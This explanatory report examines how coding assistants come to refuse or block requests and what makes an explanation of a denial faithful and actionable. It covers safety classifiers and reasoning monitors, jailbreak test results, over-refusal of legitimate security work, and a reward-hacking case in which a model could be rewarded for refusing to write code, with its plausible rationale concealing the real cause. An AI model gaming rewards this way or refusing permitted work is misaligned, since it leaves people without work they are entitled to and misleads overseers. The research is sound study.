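# Explaining why language models accept or deny coding requests

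## How language models come to accept or deny a coding request

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text, including working software. Companies sell these models as coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Someone describes a task in ordinary language, and the assistant writes a program, edits existing files or, when it works as an "agent", runs commands and checks the results itself. The assistants accept most requests, but both companies have built safeguards that block some, because an assistant that can repair a server can also help someone break into one. The safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, and the people affected often want to know why.

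Either the model itself or a safety classifier can deny a coding request. A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request on grounds of safety or policy. A block is a stop imposed by a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a request, conversation or output as allowed or not. An acceptance is the outcome in which the system produces the code, whether or not it assessed the risk. In everyday speech, people use "refused" for both refusals and blocks, as does some of the companies' own documentation.

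### The path of a request

*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security holes in his own project. Claude found one that could be fixed by changing a single line, and then the work stopped. The developer says that Anthropic's cyber safeguards intervened and that Claude pointed him to an exemption programme. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. This is one person's experience, and he did not say which Claude model he was using, so his account does not establish which safeguard stopped him. The companies behind both models have published at least an outline of the stages that such a request passes through.

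Training determines part of the outcome before a user makes a request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that writes the usage policy and then works with the staff who fine-tune the model, so that the model learns to decline harmful work and recognise attempts to produce malicious code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model the company released in September 2026, training includes simulated agent tasks, some of them seeded from real security-related usage, which teach the model to avoid dangerous actions as well as dangerous replies. This kind of training adjusts the model's parameters and does not produce a list of rules that someone could later consult to see which one applied.

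A refusal that results from training is ordinary text, and it can be partial. For example, the model may fix a security flaw in a developer's project but decline to write an attack that demonstrates it. Trained models also sometimes comply with requests they should refuse. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Because these prompts are hostile, we can infer little from the figures about everyday requests, but the failures show why neither company relies on training alone.

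The answer can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI says that under this boundary the model declines most of the dual-use work (work useful to both attackers and defenders) that the standard policy permits. Two people can therefore send the same request to the same model and get different answers, and the wording of the request would not explain the difference.

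Classifiers check the request while the model handles it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect a potentially harmful cyber task or output and then stop the model from responding. Anthropic can run several at once, each watching for one type of harm. Anthropic's support article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists memory, web search results, files and content from connected applications among the things they review, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In the developer's case, an old test file full of attack strings could in principle have triggered it. OpenAI has also added classifiers that work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input.

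The checking continues as the answer appears. Assistants usually stream their output, sending it piece by piece, and a classifier can stop the output before the first word or halfway through a function. The developer then receives a short notice with a category such as "cyber". Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat any fragment as incomplete and discard it.

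Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software calls the model, labels a classifier's block with the stop reason "refusal", but Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the model's own refusals get the same label. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these blocks from refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as standard text, and from error codes for input that fails validation. Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5 also distinguishes blocks from the model's own refusals, but describes both as arriving with the stop reason "refusal". If the streaming page is right, a developer who followed the billing guide and counted denials by that label would record the model's own refusals as normal answers.

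Classifiers can also change an answer without blocking it. If one detects a likely attempt to generate malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt (the text that the model reads before the conversation) to steer the reply. If the model then declines, its reply is a refusal by any definition, since the model wrote it, but the model might not have declined without the classifier.

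A block need not be the end of the matter either. By default, when Anthropic's classifiers flag a cyber request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 in its apps, the system runs the request again on Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and displays a notice that it has switched. Opus 4.8 has safety systems of its own and may deny the request again. If it does produce the code, the outcome is an acceptance, even though the first attempt ended in a block. Developers who use the API have to turn this fallback on themselves, and some of its details complicate any later explanation:

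- When the block comes in the middle of a streamed answer, the fallback model carries on from the text already written, so two models may have written one script.
- For roughly an hour afterwards, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model without trying the original one. The reason for a weaker answer then lies in an earlier turn.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity tasks. The company planned to move from checking whole accounts to checking individual requests in most cases, which implies that some developers were losing access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of their account's status rather than what they had just asked.

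With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model, not the user, for unauthorized behaviour. It examines the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task even when the request was unremarkable. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action first, while through the API the task ends. OpenAI concedes that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

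Finally, providers can review the account, even after the model has delivered the code. OpenAI's threat model includes a user who combines individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful workflow, which no check on a single message would catch. Anthropic looks for such patterns by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. It may respond with a warning or, in severe cases, by closing the account. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the company had begun a public beta of a similar service for business customers whose conversations it does not retain, with the data staying in the customer's own cloud.

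Providers can also restrict accounts by mistake. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports one user's claim that OpenAI banned his account after he used Codex to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions (take apart their software to learn how it works). Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, responded that nobody should be banned simply for reverse-engineering a device and said the blocks were largely accidental.

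"The assistant denied my request" can refer to a sentence the model wrote, a classifier's decision about a file, a monitor's decision about the model, or a judgment about the account. Users have trouble telling these apart, and Anthropic notes that they experience its classifiers' blocks as the model refusing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* shows this confusion in a case from autumn 2026, when game developers complained that Claude would not work on their own projects. One suspected cause was a written instruction against recreating specific existing games, which one user claimed to have found but Anthropic had not confirmed. Others said that the cyber safeguards had stopped anti-cheat work and security reviews of their own games. Removing another game's name from the request might help with the written instruction, but it would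 not help with a classifier that reacts to the project's files.

### Why code is a hard case

Safeguards have to separate harmful coding requests from harmless ones, but the two often read the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer could write that before patching a product, and an attacker could write it about somebody else's code. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it, also do much of what attackers do. They gain entry by unexpected means, raise their own privileges, move from machine to machine and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic points out that such work is high-risk because its purpose is to imitate an attack. A filter for suspicious words would therefore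 catch defenders as reliably as criminals, and perhaps more reliably, since defenders have no reason to disguise their work.

The two differ in authorization, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. Requests rarely include this information, and when they do, the model has little means of checking it, since anybody can type that they own the server. Authorization matters under the usage policy that Anthropic put into force on 12 November 2026, which, as Cornelißen reports, does not forbid security research on systems that the user owns or operates. A person can usually prove ownership of a system, but a classifier can't confirm it from a few files and a prompt. Both companies now run programmes that check users' identities and allow more security work for those who pass.

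The third difficulty is that code can be run. Someone who reads an essay about burglary still has to commit the burglary, whereas a working exploit does much of the attacker's job as soon as someone points it at a target. Agents leave even less for a person to do because they can execute the code they write. This is partly why a small amount of code can matter so much. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Yet when Anthropic tested other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same demonstration. How dangerous the code was depended on whether one gave more weight to the fact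 that it could be run or to the fact that it gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already widely available.

### Where Anthropic says it draws the line

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains the model's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Intended treatment | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block every request | Ransomware; tampering with logs |
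| High-risk dual use | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors | Penetration testing; exploit development |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find |
| Benign use | Allow | Debugging; managing software patches |

Anthropic bases the prohibited category on its judgment that the techniques in it help attackers far more than defenders, though it grants that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evading detection software. The blocks on low-risk work are also deliberate and come from what the company calls a safety margin.

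Looking for vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify. Fixing a simple or already identified flaw is benign. Finding a flaw that other widely available models could find is low-risk dual use, and finding one that they could not is high-risk. The request from the developer who wanted a scan of his own project could therefore have fallen into any of these categories, depending on what the scan found and how capable other models were at the time, and his request included neither fact.

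Anthropic says the list describes how its classifiers are currently meant to behave, and warns that they may change. What they block also depends on the model. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 allow scanning source code for vulnerabilities, while scanning compiled programs may trigger the fallback to Opus 4.8. It depends on the user too, because the tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* open penetration testing to approved organizations. The four categories are therefore good evidence of what Anthropic meant to block on Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence of why a particular request failed, since a classifier can behave differently from how it was intended to.

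Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that the stated policy allows. For a classifier, this is a false positive. Whether a block counts as an over-refusal therefore depends on which stated policy it is measured against. For example, Anthropic's usage policy does not forbid a company from testing the defences of its own server, but Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block such testing. The block is an over-refusal under the usage policy, even though the classifier did what its makers intended according to the published categories. Cornelißen notes that the usage policy allows for this, because under it a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

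### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the developer with the stalled security scan is told that his request could enable cyber harm. This makes sense to him because he had asked about vulnerabilities. But suppose the real trigger was a string in an old test file, and the same request would have gone through without that file. The message is then a plausible explanation, which is one that a reader finds convincing whether or not it gives the real cause. A faithful explanation gives what actually caused the decision, in this case the string. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, since "a test file from 2019 set off the classifier" may strike him as absurd and still be correct.

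People disagree about where a faithful explanation should come from. Some think the model's written reasons explain the decision, including its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. Others think an explanation has to pass a test, in which someone changes one feature of the request and observes whether the decision changes. Still others think the cause can be found only in the model's internals, the computations that produced the refusal or the code.

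## What an explanation of the decision has to show

Wherever an explanation comes from, it has to meet the same requirements. They are easiest to see on a decision whose causes nobody can dispute, so consider an invented one. A developer asks a coding assistant for a working exploit against a live server. She names the server but doesn't mention who owns it. The assistant applies a toy policy, which denies a request if either of these facts holds:

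- E: the request asks for a working exploit.
- T: nothing shows that the target belongs to the user.

Both hold here, and either alone would be enough. The policy is much cruder than anything Anthropic or OpenAI uses, but it consists of two written rules, so anyone can check an explanation of the denial against them.

### Four conditions of faithfulness

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. The paper intends these conditions for chains of thought, but they fit any written explanation of a denial.

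Causal relevance means that each stated reason makes a difference to the outcome. A statement is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the conclusion the same. If the assistant's explanation mentions that the server runs Linux, for example, that remark is irrelevant, because the policy would deny the request on any operating system. But this test also makes the two real reasons, T and E, seem irrelevant, even though together they are the whole cause. If the developer proves that the server is hers, T no longer holds, but E still produces a denial. If she drops the exploit, T still produces one. Each reason therefore has to be tested with the other absent. When a request doesn't ask for an exploit, T alone decides the outcome, so T is relevant.

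Causal dependence means that the stated reasoning led to the decision and wasn't made up afterwards to fit it. Suppose the program behind the toy policy checks E first, finds a match, and stops without checking T. If the assistant then tells the developer that she hasn't shown that the server is hers, the statement is true and the policy does contain such a rule, but T played no part in this denial. An explanation can therefore be correct about the request and the policy but unfaithful to the decision.

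An explanation is complete if it includes every important cause. Barez and colleagues ask for enough detail that a reader could rely on the explanation to understand or predict what the model does, not for every internal computation. If the program checks both rules, an explanation that gives only T is incomplete. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a medical exam question. Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status on arrival, although it had the largest effect on Claude's answers of any factor tested (0.32 on the paper's scale, against 0.10 for the next factor). The explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, so a reader could easily conclude that vital signs drove the answer and mental status had no effect.

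Soundness means that the reasoning meets the relevant standard of correct reasoning, such as logic or law. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also list it among conditions that are jointly necessary. For denials, it seems better to require soundness of the decision and not of the explanation. Suppose the assistant had declined because it guessed from the server's name that the server belonged to a hospital. The guess may be silly, but an explanation that reports it is faithful, and the developer needs that information if she wants to appeal.

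### Contrast, layer and closeness

When the developer asks why the assistant denied her request, she usually wants to know why it denied the request *instead of* writing the code. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) makes this difference precise. An answer to "Why?" is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. An answer to "Why not?" is a smallest set of facts such that changing them can produce a different decision. In the toy case, "Why?" has two answers, E alone and T alone, while "Why not?" has only one, E and T together. If the developer is told only that E explains the denial, she has a correct answer to "Why?" but doesn't know that T would have to change too.

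Coding assistants complicate the contrast because they can do more than allow or deny a request. The assistant could have written a harmless check for the flaw without an exploit, or the system could have passed the request to a weaker model. The explanation depends on which outcome the developer had hoped for. E and T explain why she didn't get the exploit, but T alone explains why she didn't get even the harmless check, since the check would not have involved an exploit.

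She also needs to know which layer of the system made the decision. If the model itself declined, she can show it a document proving that she owns the server and ask again. If a classifier stopped the request, the same document might not help, and could even contain something else that triggers the classifier. If OpenAI's stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts was responsible, an explanation that only discusses the request would omit the deciding factor. Identifying the layer could count as part of completeness, but it is easy to overlook because an explanation can cover every feature of the request and still leave it out.

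An explanation should also show how close the case was. Under the toy policy, we can count the facts that would have to change to reverse the decision, which is two for this request and one for a request to scan the same server. We can't do this for models with learned weights, and they may answer the same request differently on different occasions. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests of faithfulness should account for this variation and should not treat a single run as definitive evidence. If the assistant denies the exploit in ten attempts out of ten, the developer should change what she is asking for. If it denies six out of ten, the outcome was close to a coin toss, and an explanation that says the assistant applied a firm rule misleads her even if it cites the right considerations. For a classifier that produces a score, the distance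 between the score and the blocking threshold would similarly indicate how close the case was.

### Recourse

Suppose the assistant tells the developer that it denied her request because she hasn't shown that the server is hers. This is true, and the policy does contain such a rule. She finds the hosting contract, uploads it and asks again. The assistant denies the request again because she is still asking for an exploit.

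Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if changing what the explanation cites, without changing what the person asked for, can turn the denial into an acceptance. The formal definition needs only a few symbols. Let x be the denied request, described by a set of features F, and let D be the function that maps any such description to "allow" or "deny". Let G be the goal features, those that encode what the person wants. An explanation e cites some features, and Δ (delta) is the set of cited features that do not belong to G. Then:

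RV(e) = 1 if and only if D(y) = allow for some request y that matches x on every feature outside Δ.

Holding the goal fixed matters because otherwise "ask for something else" would count as advice. One rule system in Arunkumar's study rejects new software deployments that require special privileges, but none of its rules applies to updates. If the goal could change, telling people to call their new deployment an update would count as recourse.

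Arunkumar uses a result from logic to predict when a correct explanation will fail. A hitting set of several sets contains at least one member of each. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that every answer to "Why not?" is a minimal hitting set of the answers to "Why?", and vice versa. Arunkumar restates this with the goal held fixed and claims no new theory. This means an explanation gives recourse exactly when it cites something changeable from every independent reason for the denial. If it misses one reason entirely, the person leaves that reason in place, which is enough for another denial.

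In the toy case the two reasons for denial don't overlap, so an explanation has to cite both E and T. If the developer only wants to know whether her server is vulnerable, she can prove ownership and ask for a scan instead of an exploit, and the policy will allow it. A milder policy might deny exploits and scans only when nothing shows that the target belongs to the user. If she asked for both under that policy, there would again be two reasons for denial, but they would overlap because both include T, so proof of ownership would be enough for the policy to allow the request.

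But the exploit may itself be the goal, as when a penetration tester has promised a client a demonstration and a scan would not be enough. E is then a goal feature, and since E alone is enough for a denial, no explanation can give her recourse. An honest explanation would make clear that this assistant won't write the exploit whatever she proves about the server, and it would not suggest uploading a contract. A user who doesn't own the server and has no permission to test it also has no recourse, since he cannot honestly change T. Arunkumar handles such cases with a stricter measure that also holds fixed the facts a person cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship in an application for benefits.

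### How often models' explanations give recourse

Arunkumar tested this on seven rule systems. Four control access to software: two example policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules, and two templates for Gatekeeper, which accepts or rejects software deployments on a computer cluster. The other three encode US federal rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. For each system he drew 30 denials with a single reason and 30 with several, for 420 cases in all. Language models received the request, the decision and usually the text of the policy, and wrote a short explanation. They did not make any of the decisions. Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. One of the 20, Qwen3-14B, also extracted the facts cited in each explanation, including its own, and a program then checked whether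 changing those facts could reverse the decision.

In one public housing application, the family's assets were above the $100,000 limit, and they also owned a home they could live in. Either fact bars a family from public housing. Google's Gemma-4-12B explained only that the assets exceeded the limit, and it cited the correct regulation. If the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be denied again because of the house.

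Cases like this are common in the rules themselves, regardless of what a model writes. In six of the seven systems, for at least 95% of the denials with two or more independent reasons, no single correct reason gives recourse. The exception is a Cedar policy modelled on GitHub, in which the reasons share a feature, as in the milder toy policy above. For the three benefit programmes, between 45% and 86% of the denials with several reasons would stand whatever the applicant did, if citizenship and other unchangeable facts are held fixed. These figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not describe real applicants.

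Arunkumar's main finding is that the usual check on an explanation, whether the reason it cites is correct, doesn't separate explanations that give recourse from those that don't when a denial has several reasons. The study measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the small open models, correctness scored 0.93 on denials with one reason and 0.49 on denials with several. Across all 20 models, it also scored 0.49 on denials with several reasons. Of the explanations that fully covered one genuine reason, 37% still left the person denied. The number of facts an explanation cited was a much better guide, with an AUROC of 0.75.

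More capable models gave recourse more often when a denial had several reasons. The five frontier models did so in 92–99% of these denials, open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters in 44–97%, and open models of 8 to 21 billion in 23–70%. Turning on reasoning raised the rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. But every group did worse as the number of reasons increased.

| Independent reasons for the denial | Small open models | Small open models, told to name every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
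|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Cases with four or more reasons are demanding because a person would have to change 4.5 facts on average. More reasoning effort helped only some models with these cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

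Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and in this test the wording of the question strongly affected the results. When Arunkumar asked three such judges whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying the useful ones (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). He also asked them whether the request would go through if the person changed exactly the facts that the explanation named. On that question, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The second question works if the judge is strong enough, but Arunkumar needed the exact calculation to find out which judges were strong enough.

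He tried several remedies on the models that wrote the explanations:

- Telling the model to name every rule behind the denial raised all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by between 14 and 61 percentage points. It made the explanations longer, and for most of the small models a larger share of what they cited was irrelevant.
- Asking the model to tell the person exactly what would need to change had almost no effect, even though it sounds like the most direct remedy.
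- Asking it to address the person instead of an audit log helped most of the small models, but mainly because it also lifted the limit on length.
- Giving the model a computed list of every reason worked best. The three models he tried this on averaged 95%.

The strongest open model also depended heavily on seeing the policy. Without it, Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Some small models also got worse without the policy, while others improved. Gemma's result is worrying for coding assistants because a model that has to explain why a separate classifier blocked a request may not see the policy behind the block.

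Even these figures overstate the quality of the explanations, because recourse validity only requires that some change to the cited facts would work, whether or not the explanation proposes it. Arunkumar therefore also tested the changes that the explanations recommended. When 13 models addressed the person directly, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, although their recourse validity ranged from 37% to 95%.

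The study is a preprint by a single author, who also did the only human labelling, on 200 explanations. His labels and the extracting model's led to the same verdict for 95% of them. No denied applicants took part, and he used language models as the readers when he studied how readers would act on an explanation. He did not measure whether models tell people that no change will help, which is what the penetration tester most needs to hear.

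The most important limit for coding requests is that his decisions came from written rules, whereas a model's refusals come from learned weights. Nobody can list the independent reasons for a refusal in advance, so we can at best estimate recourse validity by changing what the explanation cites and resending the request. We can therefore learn little from the percentages about how well Claude or Codex explains its own refusals.

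The toy policy's logic applies to coding requests better than its numbers do. A coding request goes ahead only if the model complies, no classifier flags it and the account is in good standing, so one reason for denial is enough, as in the toy policy. A developer who learns that a classifier flagged a test file could remove the file and then find that the model declines anyway. Arunkumar's study doesn't address how often coding requests have several independent reasons for denial, but when they do, an explanation that names only one will fail in the way he describes.

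### What developers, safety teams and auditors need

Research on what programmers want explained began before assistants regularly denied requests. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), Sun, Agarwal and colleagues held nine workshops with 43 people from a large technology company. They describe the participants as software engineers, although only 17 had that job title and many of the others were researchers or data scientists. The participants saw code from early systems such as GitHub Copilot and wrote down what a fictional engineer would want to know. Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories. The most common category, with about 16% of the questions, was about what kind of input the system could take. Questions about how to change the input to get a better result ranked fifth, and "Why?" or "Why not?" questions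 ranked seventh.

That order doesn't show that programmers care little about the reasons for a refusal, because the scenarios were ordinary tasks, like converting numbers to Roman numerals, and none involved a refusal. Sun and colleagues noticed that people mostly asked "Why?" after a surprising or suspicious result, and a denial is usually both. One participant asked, "Why didn't my input work?", which is very close to what a denied developer asks. The workshops also support the emphasis on recourse. Participants liked a display of which parts of the input had influenced the code, partly because it showed them what to edit.

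In a more recent survey with similar results, *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) asked 36 engineers and engineering students about the reasoning messages that coding agents display. Many found the messages too long, and one described the agent as "monologue-ing". Several said they read them only when the answer was wrong or missing. So a developer whose request is denied is likely to read an explanation, though perhaps not a long one. That is a problem for Arunkumar's most practical remedy, naming every rule, because it makes the explanation longer. Catalan and colleagues suggest showing a short summary, with the details available on request. For a denial, the summary would need to give at least the number of independent reasons.

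The reasons also have to be specific enough to act on. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that an assistant proposing a security fix connect it to a known type of vulnerability, explain why the existing code is unsafe and identify the assumptions that the developer must check. A denial could likewise give the developer something to check, such as "Nothing in this conversation shows that you control the server you named", instead of a general statement like "this request may enable cyber harm".

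People's satisfaction with an explanation does not show whether it gives the real reason for the decision. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) recounts earlier research which found that people respond better to a refusal with an explanation than to a bare one, although they would still rather have the answer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), engineers trusted a code review tool more when it explained more, but the experiment did not test whether the explanations helped them notice when the tool was wrong. An invented reason could also make people respond better to a refusal or trust a tool more. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that where an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

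Safety teams, who train the model and set the classifiers, care less about a single denial than about how the system will handle the next thousand requests. Above all, they need the explanation to be complete, and they also need to know which layer of the system made the decision. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles. Engineers who trust that reasoning would debug the wrong part of the system. Similarly, a team that believes a missing proof of ownership caused a block might retrain the model to ask about ownership, when a classifier had actually reacted to an old test file.

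For this purpose, an imperfect explanation can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. The explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, including stronger ones. A safety team could apply this test to denials. A good explanation should let a reader predict how the model will respond if the developer proves ownership but still wants the exploit. The team can also review every reason for a denial, but the full list may not be suitable for users because, as Arunkumar acknowledges, a full list of reasons for an access denial can help an attacker probe the policy.

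Outside auditors want to know whether the system follows its published policy and treats similar requests alike, and they can't take the company's explanations on trust. In the toy case, an auditor would send a harmless request about a named server twice, once with proof of ownership and once without. If the system denied both, then T could not fully explain its decisions, even if the company said it did. The auditor would also repeat each request, in case the answers vary by chance, and run the test again later, since providers change their models and classifiers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) applies this kind of repeated outside observation to refusals on social questions. Auditors still need some help from the provider, because a denial written by the model can look the same from outside as one imposed by a classifier.

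## The view that the model's own written reasons explain the decision

When an assistant denies a request, the first explanation the developer sees is whatever the model wrote. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies, and either text might contain the reason. People who hold this view put most weight on the chain of thought, because a model generates text in small pieces, each of which depends on everything before it. If the chain of thought identifies a rule and concludes that the request breaks it, that conclusion is part of the input when the model starts its reply. On this view, the chain of thought is a step in reaching the decision, like the written lines of a long division.

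The reply can tell the developer much less than the chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) gives an example from GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. When asked to help equip a fentanyl laboratory, the model named the policy category "Illicit behavior" in its chain of thought and concluded that it had to refuse. Its whole reply was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," which left out the reason.

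### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

The view is most convincing for models trained to reason about a safety policy. OpenAI used its version of this training, called deliberative alignment, on GPT-OSS-20B. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to coding assistants. Its University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign team was competing in an Amazon challenge in which some university teams built safe coding models and others attacked them.

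The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers put detailed rules into the prompt. The rules required the model to analyse the user's intent and work through a checklist, listed what it may and may not provide, and described the specific coding weaknesses that the request might lead to. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses, each an analysis followed by an answer, and kept one that passed their automatic checks. They then fine-tuned the model on the kept responses. The fine-tuning examples contained only a short reminder of the safety guidelines, so the model had to learn to recall the detailed rules itself.

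The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses to a prompt and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earn rewards. A program scanned the code for vulnerabilities, and a second language model judged whether the response would help an attacker. Other checks tested whether the code worked, whether the model had declined harmless security questions, and whether the analysis came before the answer.

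In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Python function that sends an email and adds that security measures should not be considered. In its analysis, the model identifies that instruction as the critical part, and it declines to write code that intentionally leaves security out. This explanation is more useful than a bare apology because the developer can see which sentence to delete.

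Liu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gave a safe response to 99.2% of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. On prompts written by the competition's attackers, it scored 98.2%, while five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, scored between 91.8% and 96.4%. It still answered 92.7% of 750 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, slightly fewer than Claude Sonnet 4's 96.1%. On the team's own test of 589 short, harmless coding requests containing security terms, it answered 93.5% with secure code, and none of the other models exceeded 87.6%.

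These results show that a model can learn to write a safety analysis and still be useful. Whether the analysis produces the refusals is a separate question, and the team's experiment with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model makes it harder to answer yes:

| Test of the 14B model | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with cyberattacks: safe responses | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
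| Competition attackers' prompts: safe responses | 96.1% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Harmless prompts resembling attacks: answered | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Harmless coding requests with security terms: answered with secure code | 83.9% | 84.7% | 97.3% |

The model already handled nearly all the malicious requests safely before it was trained to write analyses, so its refusals of such requests are weak evidence that the analyses affect its decisions. It improved more on harmless requests, as we would expect if it had started to consider what the user wants instead of reacting to alarming words. But the rewards also penalised it for declining harmless questions, which could have produced the same improvement even if the analyses had no effect. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure only the answers, and none of the rewards depended on whether the answer followed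 from the analysis.

Under an early version of the rewards, the model could earn full reward on secure coding tasks by writing no code, because a response without code has no vulnerabilities. The researchers fixed this by giving a refusal only 0.8 of the reward for secure code. A model that had learned the original shortcut would have refused because refusing earned full reward, but the required format would still have had it write a safety analysis first. A developer reading that analysis would have found a plausible reason for the refusal but would not have learned that the reward had caused it.

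There is some evidence that the analyses contributed to the learning. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning without the first stage was ineffective, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the fact that the untrained model could not write good enough analyses. However, text can help a model even when its meaning doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering. They also cite experiments in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

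The competition entry also shows that a first-person refusal may not come from the model. Liu and colleagues added a filter that searched the model's output for 13 kinds of risky code and replaced any match with "Sorry, your request may induce insecure code. Therefore, I cannot further extend the assistance." A developer would naturally read this as the model's reason for refusing, although the model had written the code. When the filter wrongly rejected safe code, the message sometimes confused the model and made it easier to attack later in the conversation.

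### Whether the reasoning affects refusals

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the link between reasoning and refusal using 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts and four open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, and two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. For each prompt, each model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five replies from each chain. An automatic grader scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

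If a model decides before it starts reasoning, its decision shouldn't depend on which of the five chains of thought it continues from. If the reasoning affects the decision, replies from the same chain should agree with each other more than replies from different chains. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured agreement with the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0 when all the scores are the same and 0.5 when half are 0 and half are 1.

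| Model | Average compliance score | Spread across all replies to a prompt | Spread with the reasoning fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
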